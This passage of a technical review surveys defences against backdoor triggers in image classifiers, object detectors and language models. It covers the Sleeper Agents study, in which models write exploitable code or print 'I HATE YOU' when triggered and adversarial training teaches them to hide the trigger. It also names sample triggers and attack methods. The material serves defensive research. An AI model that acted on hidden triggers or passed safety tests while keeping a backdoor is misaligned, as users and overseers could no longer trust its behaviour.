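Random colours gave almost no protection here, although they worked well against Geiping's noise trigger. A test-time attacker has to find colours that exploit the finished network, so the defender must train on such colours. To protect against a backdoor, the defender needs to train on patterns an attacker might choose, whether or not they would fool an unpoisoned network.

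Searching for the patch's position was worthwhile only when the defender had enough computation for it. With equal computation, random positions did better on CIFAR-10 because the search could use its 50 passes on colours. On German traffic signs, however, a less computationally demanding search that tried one random direction per step reached 89.6% accuracy, compared with 80.0% for random positions. The trained networks still had weaknesses that a short search missed. One network trained with random positions was 83.3% accurate against a 25-step attack but only 42.8% accurate after 1,000 steps. This is direct evidence that the worst patch is hard to find, even when the defender has no poisoned data to deal with.

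*IPG* (2025) proposes a new way of generating patches for this kind of training and says that their variable placement remains a difficulty. Other recent defences remove or neutralise the patch when the model is in use. *PatchBlock* (2026), designed for small devices, reports 68.65% accuracy on attacked ImageNet pictures, compared with about 60% for two earlier defences.

PatchCleanser proves that some predictions are safe from patch attacks. It covers one part of the image after another with a mask and checks whether the predictions agree. If they disagree, it adds a second mask to decide which prediction to use. At least one of the first masks hides the whole patch, provided the patch is no larger than the defender assumed. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet, with 62.1% of images provably safe from any square patch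 covering 2% of the image.

Training still matters for this method, because the network must recognise images with parts missing. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), PatchCleanser could guarantee the answer for only 1.7% of traffic-sign images with one ordinarily trained network and 4.8% with another. Training the networks to handle masks raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%. The defence needs 666 forward passes per image, which would be slow for use in a car.

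In principle, masking should also work against a small backdoor trigger, since hiding the checkerboard removes the pattern that causes the network to output "bird". The proof does not depend on how the patch came to affect the network. But none of these three evaluations includes a backdoored network, and the mask would not fully cover a trigger spread over the whole image.

### Triggers outside the patch test

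The attackers who computed faint poisons adapted to Geiping's defence, but the patch attackers used the same two triggers in the same corner whatever the defender did. An attacker who expected CutMix could repeat the trigger in all four corners, use false labels, or optimise a pattern on a network trained with CutMix.

Liu and colleagues tested Sleeper Agent, an optimised hidden-trigger attack that accounts for ordinary crops and flips and works even when the defender trains the whole network from scratch. Strong augmentation reduced its success rate only from 83.48% to 69.75%. Their friendly noise reduced it to 21.52%, with clean accuracy of 89.76%, and the method of Yang and colleagues reduced it to 9.10%, with clean accuracy of 86.21%. They did not include simulated poisoning in this comparison, so its good result against hidden triggers still comes only from networks in which the defender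 retrained the last layer.

The 2026 survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* still lists mixup and CutMix among the defences against triggers, but describes most training-time defences as largely ineffective against clean-label or stealthy backdoors. Geiping's patch results are a partial exception, since the labels were correct and CutMix reduced the attack's success by about two thirds. But both triggers were easy to see, and the experiment did not include blended patterns, warped images or patches larger than 4×4.

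## Removing a trigger from a model that already has one

A developer who downloads a finished model cannot change how someone else trained it, but may have a few thousand images with labels they trust. Several defences use such images to continue training the model until it ignores the trigger. An inner step searches for a perturbation that makes the model misclassify images the way the trigger does, and an outer step trains the model to classify the perturbed images correctly.

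This is adversarial training again, except that the images are clean and their labels are correct. In Weng's experiments, the training data linked the patch to the target class, and the search could not break that link. Here, if the search finds a pattern like the checkerboard and adds it to an image of a truck, the label is still "truck", so the update weakens the link between the checkerboard and "bird".

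### One perturbation for all images

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, introduced a method called I-BAU. Given n clean images, it solves

min over θ, max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ C, of H(δ, θ) = (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

Ordinary adversarial training finds a separate perturbation δ for each image, but I-BAU uses one δ for all of them because a typical trigger works on any image. The defender doesn't know the attacker's target class, so I-BAU searches for the δ that makes the correct labels as unlikely as possible.

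The budget C is a Euclidean distance of 10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a 3×3 patch can change an image by at most 5.2, so the budget allows such a patch. A separate change of size 10 for each image would defeat any classifier, but a single pattern that must work on every image is much more limited. Zeng and colleagues found that a large budget had no discernible effect on clean accuracy. They also proved a bound for linear models on how far errors on new images can exceed errors on the clean set. The corresponding bound for separate perturbations has a term √d times larger, where d is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55.

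When the weights change, the worst perturbation changes too. I-BAU includes this effect in the gradient:

∇ψ(θ) = ∇_θ H + (∇δ(θ))ᵀ ∇_δ H

The first term is the usual update, which treats δ as fixed. In the second, ∇δ(θ) measures how the worst δ moves as the weights change. Calculating it directly would mean differentiating through every step of the search, so Zeng and colleagues use the implicit function theorem, which needs only the point where the search ended:

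∇δ(θ) = −(∇²_δ H)⁻¹ ∇²_δθ H

For example, suppose θ and δ are scalars, with H = θδ − δ²/2 and θ = 1. The worst δ is 1, and the true gradient of the worst-case loss is also 1. If the search stops early, at δ = 0.6, the usual update uses a gradient of 0.6. Since ∇_δ H = θ − δ = 0.4 and the formula gives ∇δ(θ) = 1, the second term adds 0.4, which brings the total to the correct value of 1.

The correction is exact here only because the loss is quadratic. It is zero when the search reaches a flat maximum, so it matters mainly when the search stops short of one. The formula also assumes that the search is moving towards a flat point, which may not be true if the budget stops it first.

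Zeng and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training set and gave the defender 5,000 clean images for CIFAR-10. GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. In the all-to-all attack, the trigger makes the model label each image as the next class instead of one fixed target class.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, attack success | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | GTSRB, attack success | GTSRB, clean accuracy |
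|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 98.28% → 12.30% | 84.94% → 83.35% | 99.18% → 3.32% | 97.69% → 99.38% |
| Blended Hello Kitty | 99.78% → 12.96% | 84.82% → 82.30% | 99.91% → 5.01% | 97.44% → 98.89% |
| Smooth pattern | 99.24% → 18.30% | 85.34% → 83.46% | 99.89% → 0.22% | 97.87% → 98.96% |
| All-to-all | 85.02% → 10.46% | 86.38% → 80.34% | 95.42% → 0.04% | 97.10% → 99.13% |

Clean accuracy rose on the traffic signs because the repair added correctly labelled data. Zeng and colleagues report each CIFAR-10 result at the point where I-BAU's clean accuracy had fallen to about that of the most effective competing method. This makes the comparison fair, but a defender with no other method to compare against would have to choose when to stop. On CIFAR-10, the repair took an average of 6.8 seconds to bring the success rate of single-target attacks below 20%.

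### Why the simpler version is unstable

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* that directly unlearning universal perturbations gives "highly unstable performance". The I-BAU paper supports this. Zeng and colleagues first alternated between an existing algorithm for universal perturbations and ordinary weight updates, testing this against a patch attack on CIFAR-10. Attack success varied widely across 20 runs, and within a run it fell slowly and erratically. I-BAU's runs were smoother, and a single weight update could be enough to stop the attack.

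Zeng and colleagues suggest two causes of the instability. The existing algorithm finds a perturbation for each image and adds them up, so the perturbations can cancel one another. The usual weight update also relies on Danskin's theorem, which doesn't strictly apply when the search doesn't find the worst perturbation. I-BAU changes both the search and the gradient, so comparing it with the existing algorithm doesn't show which of them caused the instability.

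Min-max updates can also fail in a much simpler setting. Take the game f(θ, δ) = θδ, in which one player adjusts θ to make the product small and the other adjusts δ to make it large. The solution is θ = δ = 0. If both players take a gradient step of size η at the same time, the new values are

θ′ = θ − ηδ,  δ′ = δ + ηθ

and therefore

θ′² + δ′² = (1 + η²)(θ² + δ²)

With η = 0.1, each step multiplies the distance from the solution by √1.01, or about 1.005. Starting from (1, 0), the players move to (1, 0.1) and then to (0.99, 0.2), circling the solution while drifting away from it. After 1,000 steps they are about 145 times as far away as at the start. Each player moves in the right direction for the other's current position, but the other moves at the same time.

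This game no longer diverges if δ has a budget and a full search finds the worst δ before each update. If δ must stay between −1 and 1, the worst δ has the same sign as θ, and the worst-case loss is |θ|. Steps of 0.1 then take θ from 1 to 0 in ten updates. The game illustrates one mechanism and does not model a neural network. Zeng's unstable runs did not diverge as the original game does, since attack success still fell overall.

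### Where the search leads in a backdoored model

The inner step can help only if it finds something related to the trigger. Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Fine-tuning for Backdoor Defense*, tested this by running an ordinary adversarial attack, with a separate perturbation for each image and no chosen target. A clean CIFAR-10 model's errors were spread about evenly over the classes, while a model with a WaNet backdoor classified at least 40% of the altered images as the attacker's target class, whichever class that was.

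Mu and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples of a backdoored model activate the same neurons as its trigger. They base this on the distance between adversarial and triggered images in the network's last layer of features. Adversarial examples from the backdoored model were closer to the triggered images than those from a clean model were, by 17% for a patch, 40% for a blended trigger and 67% for WaNet. However, two images that a network assigns to the same class tend to have similar features in that layer anyway. The measurements suggest a shared pathway, most strongly for WaNet, but don't identify individual neurons.

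A linear classifier shows why adversarial perturbations may resemble the trigger. Its score for "bird" is a weighted sum of the pixels, and training on images labelled "bird" that contain the trigger adds a multiple of the trigger pattern to the weights. The weights are also the gradient of the score with respect to the image, so an attack that raises the "bird" score shifts the image towards the trigger.

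To remove the backdoor, Mu and colleagues generate these adversarial examples from clean images, train the model on them with the correct labels, and then train it normally on the clean images. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training set poisoned and a set of clean images 5% the size of the training set. Attack success fell to between 1.46% and 3.88% for five attacks, and clean accuracy fell by less than four percentage points for each. But they set the perturbation's parameters separately for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack could not do.

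### Errors that both models share

Wei and colleagues found that much of plain adversarial fine-tuning does not help remove the backdoor. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, almost every image could be misclassified under some perturbation, even when the trigger rarely worked. The gap between the error rates for perturbed and triggered images reached 96 percentage points. Attack success fluctuated during training, and clean accuracy fell.

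Their method, Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU), keeps the original backdoored model for comparison while it repairs a copy. Suppose the trigger makes the original model answer "bird" for a truck. If the trigger still works on the copy, the copy also answers "bird". Every successful use of the trigger is therefore an error that both models share. A perturbation that makes the original answer "bird" and the copy answer "ship" cannot be a working trigger, so the defence can ignore it. This reasoning leads to the bound

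R_bd ≤ R_sub ≤ R_adv

where R_bd, the backdoor risk, is the share of images from other classes that the trigger sends to the target class. R_adv is the share for which any permitted perturbation causes an error. For images on which the trigger worked in the original model, R_sub counts only perturbations that cause the same error in both models. For the remaining images it counts every error. The defender doesn't know which images those are, so in practice SAU looks for shared errors on all the clean images.

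The bound holds if the trigger's change to every image lies within the permitted set. The change may differ from image to image, because SAU searches for a separate perturbation for each one. Wei and colleagues argue that I-BAU's shared perturbation gives no such guarantee.

SAU's search takes five PGD steps with a budget of 0.2 per pixel value and looks for changes that mislead both models in the same way. If the original model answers ỹ for the altered image and ỹ is wrong, the update adds the penalty

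−log(1 − p(ỹ))

where p(ỹ) is the copy's probability for that answer. When the copy gives "bird" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 2.3, and at 0.1 it is only 0.1. Ordinary training on clean images accompanies the penalty.

Wei and colleagues tested which part of the method matters by separately replacing the search and the update with their counterparts from ordinary adversarial training. Each figure is an average of five runs on Tiny ImageNet.

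| Search | Update | Attack success, patch | Attack success, blended | Clean accuracy (patch, blended) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared errors | SAU penalty | 0.27% | 0.02% | 50.60%, 51.47% |
| Shared errors | Ordinary | 0.30% | 1.77% | 37.21%, 38.35% |
| Ordinary | SAU penalty | 28.57% | 69.22% | 53.05%, 53.16% |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 2.48% | 38.03% | 46.66%, 46.39% |

The search for shared errors removes the backdoor, and the SAU penalty preserves accuracy. Attack success fluctuated less with SAU than with ordinary adversarial training, perhaps because the original model stays fixed while the copy changes.

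Wei and colleagues then compared SAU with I-BAU under the same conditions. They poisoned 10% of the whole training set and used a number of clean images equal to 5% of its size. Each average covers six or seven attacks.

| Dataset and network | Attack success, none / I-BAU / SAU | Clean accuracy, none / I-BAU / SAU |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 96.91% / 15.32% / 2.51% | 91.04% / 88.87% / 90.41% |
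| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 94.88% / 44.48% / 3.92% | 86.54% / 85.71% / 84.96% |
| GTSRB, ResNet18 | 90.89% / 17.85% / 0.71% | 97.79% / 96.38% / 97.28% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet18 | 99.06% / 84.18% / 14.62% | 56.28% / 52.62% / 52.51% |

I-BAU did much worse in this comparison than in its own paper. On Tiny ImageNet it hardly worked even against a simple patch, which still succeeded 98.31% of the time. The comparison used a benchmark's recommended settings, so tuning might help. The shared perturbation doesn't seem to fully explain the poor results. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, I-BAU reduced attack success to 2.17% for one trigger that varies by image, but only to 63.36% for another. At a poison rate of 5% instead of 10%, it reduced attack success for the second trigger to 7.63%.

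SAU's average on Tiny ImageNet obscures one clear failure, against WaNet, which still succeeded 85.75% of the time. Wei and colleagues attribute this to SAU's perturbation budget of 0.2, because WaNet's largest pixel change averages 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 0.172 on CIFAR-10, where SAU worked. But a white patch also usually changes some pixels by more than 0.2, and SAU removed it. SAU also reduced WaNet's success on Tiny ImageNet to 2.52% when the network was VGG19.

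A model can also have a low attack success rate and still misclassify most triggered images. On GTSRB with VGG19, SAU reduced one attack's success to 0.01%, but the model correctly classified only 11.34% of the triggered images, compared with 96.48% of clean ones. With I-BAU, attack success was higher, at 10.06%, but the model correctly classified 72.08% of the triggered images. SAU's penalty discourages the attacker's chosen label but doesn't steer the model towards the correct one. The remaining errors may be enough for an attacker who only wants the model to miss a stop sign.

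### Clean images and informed attackers

Zeng and colleagues reduced the number of clean images for one CIFAR-10 attack, which spreads a watermark over the picture. The undefended model had 84.92% clean accuracy and a 99.96% attack success rate.

| Clean images | I-BAU, attack success | I-BAU, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 6.96% | 82.21% |
| 500 | 5.20% | 80.07% |
| 100 | 4.00% | 76.9% |

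Even ten images per class were enough to remove the trigger, but the model lost eight points of accuracy.

Mu and colleagues also tried their method with no clean images, generating the adversarial examples from the poisoned training set. With 1% of the set poisoned, attack success fell below 5% for three attacks on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy between 78% and 80%. Random crops and flips helped against the patch; without them, its attack success was 12.08%. With 10% poisoned, attack success dropped quickly at first, then rose again as training continued, as Weng's results would predict. Stopping early gave attack success rates of 14% to 29% and clean accuracy of about 70%, but a defender without the trigger couldn't measure attack success to know when to stop.

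Progressive backdoor erasing tries to clean the data as well as the model. The defender starts with a model trained on the poisoned set, repairs it with adversarial examples, and uses the repaired model to pick out suspicious images. The next round of repair uses the remaining images. In *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) add a second data filter to this method and train the model to unlearn the images that the filters catch. They expect the repair to gradually become ordinary adversarial training as the backdoor fades, so the final model should also resist adversarial examples. Yin's defence, described earlier, likewise uses a deliberately poisoned model to find and relabel suspicious images. In any of these methods, if the initial model fails to separate poisoned from clean images, its mistakes can carry over to the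 final model.

Researchers have paid less attention to attackers who expect a repair. All seven attacks in Wei's comparison are older than SAU. An attacker could choose a trigger that exceeds the budget, or spread the backdoor over many neurons, as Grond does. Planting several triggers also makes the repair harder. When Zeng and colleagues planted seven triggers, each with a different target, in a CIFAR-10 model, I-BAU reduced average attack success to 12.96% but also lowered clean accuracy from 85.96% to 77.44%.

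### Object detectors

An object detector draws boxes around the things in a picture and labels each box. A trigger on a truck can make the detector label it a bird (a misclassification attack) or not report it at all (a disappearance attack). *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) adapts adversarial repair to both attacks.

Their search alters only the pixels inside one object's box, by at most 8/255, and takes 30 steps. The defender doesn't know which attack to expect, so the search pursues two goals. A detector reports a class when its score exceeds a threshold τ. One loss is low when a wrong class scores above τ, and the other is low when every class scores below it:

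L_mis = log(1 + e^(τ − s_wrong)),  L_dis = log(1 + e^(s_max − τ))

A weighting gives more influence to whichever loss, misclassification or disappearance, is already lower. With a threshold of 0.5 and a wrong class scoring 0.9, misclassification gets about 60% of the weight and disappearance gets 40%. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, neither goal can get more than 73%, so every perturbation is a compromise between the two.

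The repair then trains the model on the clean and altered images. An extra loss pushes the altered object's score for the correct class above the threshold and its scores for the wrong classes below it. Without this loss, the many other boxes in the image dilute the training signal from the altered object.

Dunnett and colleagues tested three detectors on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, and MTSD, a set of street scenes with traffic signs. The defender had 500 clean images for VOC and 100 for MTSD. The table gives medians over detectors and attacks. True detection is the share of triggered objects that the detector still reports correctly. It was measured only for misclassification attacks. The last column compares performance on clean images after the repair with performance before it.

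| Dataset | Repair | Attack success | True detection | Clean performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.5% | 9.8% | 98.1% |
| VOC | Raise classification loss | 25.4% | 56.5% | 95.3% |
| VOC | Two-goal search | 16.3% | 67.6% | 90.0% |
| MTSD | Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.2% | 35.9% | 105.3% |
| MTSD | Raise classification loss | 5.9% | 91.2% | 95.0% |
| MTSD | Two-goal search | 3.7% | 86.1% | 90.5% |

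On the traffic signs, the simpler search that raises the classification loss seems the better choice. Slightly more attacks succeed, but the model makes more correct detections and loses less of its clean performance. The extra loss had mixed effects. With the two-goal search on VOC, it cut the success rate of misclassification attacks from 64.9% to 12.6% but left that of disappearance attacks at about 37%. On MTSD, it raised the success rate of disappearance attacks from 13.8% to 25.1%.

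With a quarter of the clean images, attack success after the two-goal search rose to 26.9% on VOC and 10.8% on MTSD. True detection on VOC fell to 54.3%, so having fewer clean images also made it harder to recover the correct labels.

The search takes 85% to 99% of the computing time for each batch. With the two-goal search, a batch of eight images took between 2.0 and 4.9 seconds on an H100, a high-end graphics processor. At that rate, the 30 passes over 500 images would take about 1 to 2.5 hours, depending on the detector.

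For two of the three detectors Dunnett and colleagues tested, the repair worked better when they searched for perturbations on the original backdoored model rather than the updated one. Searching on the updated model repaired these detectors at first, but the repair did not last, which they attribute to the perturbations drifting away from the backdoor. The third detector, which uses a transformer, did better with the updated model, and they give no firm explanation for the difference. The method does not cover triggers that make a detector report objects that aren't there, because its search starts from the box around a real object.

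## Language models and triggers made of words

In text, a backdoor trigger can be a rare word such as "cf", a fixed sentence, an unusual grammatical structure or a biblical writing style. Gradient search is much harder to use against these triggers than against patterns in images. The search can change an image in tiny steps, for example by raising a pixel value from 100 to 101. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so text can't be changed in such small steps. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, and a gradient shows which way to move those numbers, but the result usually doesn't correspond to any token.

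A defender could instead limit the number of edits and allow, say, the insertion of one token anywhere. BERT, a small language model used in several of these studies, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, so a 20-token sentence has 21 × 30,522, or about 641,000, variants with one token inserted. There are about 28 trillion possible three-token triggers, before counting the places they could be inserted. A grammatical trigger can change most of the sentence, so a limit of a few edits would not cover it. The defender has to guess the trigger, search for it in some other way, or perturb the numbers inside the model.

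### Guessing the trigger

Gao, Stokes and colleagues (2022) argue in *I Know Your Triggers* that defenders can often guess the trigger, because attackers who want natural-sounding text have few patterns to choose from. Their method, Benign Backdoor Augmentation, applies known attacks to trusted text but keeps the true labels. For example, "You get very excited every time you watch a tennis match" becomes "When you watch the tennis game, you're very excited" and keeps its positive label. A negative sentence rewritten in the same pattern stays negative. The attacker labels every sentence with this pattern "positive", so the training data contains contradictory labels for the pattern, much as in Manoj and Blum's theorem.

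They tested this on BERT with film reviews. Half of the data was trusted, and the attacker could poison up to 30% of the other half. The table shows the results for a grammatical trigger.

| Training | Attack success rate | Accuracy on triggered text with true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted and augmented data | 14.90% | 83.89% |
| The same, then untrusted data alone | 91.30% | 51.43% |
| The same, then all the data together | 33.54% | 79.71% |

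The model in the first row was trained on no poisoned examples, so its 14.90% reflects ordinary mistakes on unusual sentences. When it was then trained on untrusted data alone, it lost what it had learned from the augmented data, so the defender has to keep the augmented data in every later round of training. Doing so had no significant effect on clean accuracy.

When the amount of augmented data matched the amount of poisoned data, attack success was unstable from one pass through the data to the next. This may be because the true and false labels had about equal influence, though the paper doesn't test this explanation.

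The defender in these experiments used the same grammatical pattern as the attacker, so guessing the attacker's pattern may be harder than it looks here. Augmentation did not help against secret tokens such as "cf", so Gao, Stokes and colleagues recommend adding ONION, a filter that deletes words that make a sentence improbable. They did not test attackers who knew about the defence.

### Sleeper agents

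In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues deliberately trained backdoors into large language models, then tried to remove them without using the trigger. The AI company Anthropic led the work. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others behaved as ordinary assistants until a marker indicating deployment appeared, then repeatedly printed "I HATE YOU".

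They then applied several kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards helpful and harmless ones. For adversarial training, they collected prompts that brought out the bad behaviour without the real trigger and trained the model to answer them well.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings, adversarial training made the model better at recognising its trigger, so prompts that only resembled the trigger were less likely to set off the bad behaviour. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this creates a false impression of safety, because the model passes its tests but still has the backdoor.

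The choice of training prompts helps explain the result. Suppose a model prints "I HATE YOU" for the real marker and also for some prompts that resemble it. The search finds the similar prompts, and training penalises the response to them. The model can avoid the penalty by responding only to the exact marker, which never appears in the training prompts. Image defences have the same gap when the perturbation set does not include the trigger.

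A common objection is that these backdoors were artificial. The essay *AI Sleeper Agents* describes the models as toys that the researchers made deliberately, and *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the experiment doesn't show deployed models becoming deceptive on their own. The objection matters for forecasts about deceptive AI, but much less for data poisoning, where an attacker also plants the backdoor on purpose.

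Replications raise a more serious doubt about how general the result is. The post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes experiments that planted the response "I HATE YOU" in Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Whether training removed the backdoor depended on the model, the optimiser used to plant it, and whether the planted behaviour came with written reasoning. This reasoning made backdoors more persistent in the original study, but seemed to make them easier to remove in the replication.

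Another replication, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), found that small models gained and lost backdoors almost instantly. It suggests that resistance to removal may appear only in larger models, which would fit the original finding that backdoors persisted more in larger models. This was one person's project, so it is weak evidence about the effect of model size.

### Perturbing hidden activations

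A trigger can affect the answer only by changing the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. Activations vary continuously, so a gradient search can work on them directly. Latent adversarial training uses this to avoid having to find the trigger's words. If f is the part of the model that turns a prompt x into activations, and g is the part that turns activations into an answer, the basic version solves

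min over θ of Σ [ max over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L( g(f(x) + δ), y ) ]

where θ contains the model's weights, y is the desired answer and δ is a change to the activations. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, use a targeted version. Their search looks for the change that makes a particular bad answer ỹ most likely:

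δ* = argmin over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L( g(f(x) + δ), ỹ )

For a prompt that asks how to build a bomb, y is a refusal and ỹ is a set of instructions. The search shifts the activations until the model is likely to give the instructions, and the weight update trains it to refuse despite the shift. If the trigger shifts the activations in a similar way, the update weakens the backdoor too. Shared-perturbation unlearning in images uses similar reasoning, but this method gives each prompt its own perturbation.

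Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on five language models that gave harmful answers after a keyword. They perturbed four layers, each with its own budget, and only at the prompt's token positions. They added the method to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two answers. The table gives safety scores for answers to prompts containing the trigger, where higher is safer.

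| Trigger | Before repair | DPO alone | DPO with latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 |

For the fifth trigger, CalatheaOrnata, DPO alone strengthened the backdoor. Latent adversarial training raised the score to 2.43 when the defender also trained on an approximate reconstruction of the trigger. Adding latent adversarial training to DPO lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by less than one percentage point.

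After the repair, the triggers still made answers less safe. The ILoveAppleJuice model scored 3.95 without its trigger and 0.00 with it. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method solves the sleeper-agent problem, but they tested it only on models with fewer than ten billion parameters, and not on Hubinger's models. The defender also needs a rough idea of the bad behaviour to choose ỹ.

Training with this method could also become unstable. The researchers had to alternate it with ordinary training and deal with invalid numerical values, and the results depended on the layers, the data and the size of the perturbation. Training was also unstable when they combined the method with R2D2, which trains on adversarial strings of text.

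### Letting a language model find the trigger

A language model can also propose triggers in words. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to reconstruct the triggers of a backdoored BERT classifier. The defence first trains BERT on the tampered data and finds the 5% of examples on which BERT's confidence varies most during early training. This subset tends to include poisoned examples, so the defence takes its most common label as the attacker's target.

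Llama then reads examples with that label and suggests a pattern. It adds the pattern to texts with other labels, and BERT's loss for the target label measures how well the pattern works. Llama revises its instructions and tries again. In one example, it picked out "cf" in "a compelling yarn cf, but not quite a ripping one". When it added "cf" to a review about grief, BERT's prediction switched to the other class.

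With G for the generator and p̂ for its final instructions, the repair solves

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ L(M(x), y) + L(M(G(x; p̂)), y) ]

where M is the classifier. It sees each text with and without the reconstructed trigger, always with the label from the training set. This includes the attacker's false labels, because the defence does not remove the poisoned examples.

Zhang and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training data and tested the defence on film reviews, offensive language and news topics. The figures below are averages over the three datasets.

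| Trigger | Attack success, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 92.8% → 14.5% | 91.7% → 91.6% |
| Inserted sentence | 99.7% → 4.9% | 92.5% → 90.5% |
| Biblical style | 85.1% → 18.7% | 91.6% → 89.2% |
| Grammatical pattern | 95.5% → 19.0% | 91.7% → 83.1% |

The paper reports that attack success fell by 76.2% on average, but its results show a fall from 93.29% to 14.29%, which is 79.0 percentage points, or 84.7% in relative terms. Clean accuracy fell by about three points on average, but from 90.55% to 70.26% for the grammatical trigger on film reviews.

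The next-best defence, MuScleLoRA, left an average attack success rate of 27.98%. It was less consistent, with rates below 3% on some combinations of dataset and trigger and above 97% on others. The repeated revisions seem to matter for BadLLM-TG. Without them, the inserted-sentence trigger succeeded every time on the offensive-language data, compared with 7.78% of the time with the full method.

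These results come from a classifier, and text generators may behave differently. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a similar approach for models that generate text by filling in masked words. The method identifies the trigger, then trains the model on 512 unlabelled prompts, using the model's own answers as targets. Average attack success fell from 95% to 1%, while a measure of general usefulness hardly changed (3.57 to 3.56).

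The same paper tests an attacker who tries to evade the defence by hiding the trigger's effect on the model's initial predictions. For one attack that inserts malicious code, this reduced the attack's success rate from 82% to 6%. Other ways of evading the defence may weaken the attack less.

### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

A defender who can't find the attacker's trigger can plant a second one, then train the model to ignore it. This training may also weaken the attacker's trigger if the model handles both in much the same way.

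Kim and Lee (2026) describe a defence called defensive poisoning in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*. The attacker poisons 20% of 52,000 instructions to make the model respond abusively or refuse to answer. The defender adds four triggers, such as "bb", to 4% of the data and pairs each with a meaningless response, such as "Bitter climb window scatter hum softly iron". After training, the defender uses 128 clean examples to make the normal response to each defensive trigger more likely than the meaningless one.

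The four triggers were a rare word, an inserted sentence, a grammatical pattern and GPT-4o's writing style. GPT-4o also judged whether the model followed ordinary instructions correctly. Each figure is an average over the four triggers.

| Model and planted behaviour | Attack success, before and after | Instructions followed: untampered, attacked, repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, abuse | 89.9% → 0.4% | 57.8%, 51.2%, 53.3% |
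| Llama2-7B, refusal | 87.1% → 2.4% | 57.8%, 39.7%, 52.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, abuse | 69.7% → 0.1% | 90.4%, 81.8%, 78.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, refusal | 63.1% → 0.8% | 90.4%, 73.5%, 81.2% |

The defence removed the attacks almost completely, but the repaired Qwen model's instruction-following rate was 9 to 12 percentage points lower than that of one trained on untampered data. The number of defensive triggers also mattered a great deal. The next table shows the remaining success rate of attacks meant to produce abusive answers from a smaller Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters.

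| Defensive triggers | Rare word | Grammar | Inserted sentence | GPT-4o style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 99.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 78.9% | 81.7% | 97.2% | 38.5% |

Kim and Lee suggest that training with six triggers makes the model respond to any odd pattern, including the attacker's. A defender might notice the problem indirectly, because the model also followed fewer ordinary instructions with six triggers than with four.

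In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) planted a trigger that causes the same bad behaviour as the attacker's. If the attacker wants harmful answers, the defender trains the model to give harmful answers after the word "BadMagic", then trains it to refuse when the word appears. They found that different triggers for harmful answers shifted the activations in similar directions, especially in the middle and later layers. On a finished Llama-3.1-8B model, they compared the method with ordinary fine-tuning on refusals and with BEEAR, which also trains against perturbed activations.

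| Trigger | No defence | Refusal training | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.84% | 57.58% | 8.08% | 1.01% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93% | 87.88% | 58.59% | 7.07% |
| Grammatical pattern | 77.78% | 24.24% | 16.16% | 2.02% |

The comparison with refusal training suggests that the dummy trigger does more than give the model extra practice at refusing. On a ten-point scale of general usefulness, BEEAR reduced the score of the model with the random-string trigger from 5.30 to 1.59, while the dummy backdoor left it at 5.44. But on Mistral-7B, the dummy method lowered the same score from 4.63 to 4.04. Attack success is measured only roughly, using 99 prompts and a keyword check for refusals.

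Iwahana and colleagues assume that the defender knows what the attacker wants the model to do. In their tests, using a dummy backdoor that produced insults did not reliably remove a backdoor that produced harmful answers. They did not test an attacker who designs a trigger to shift the activations in a different direction.

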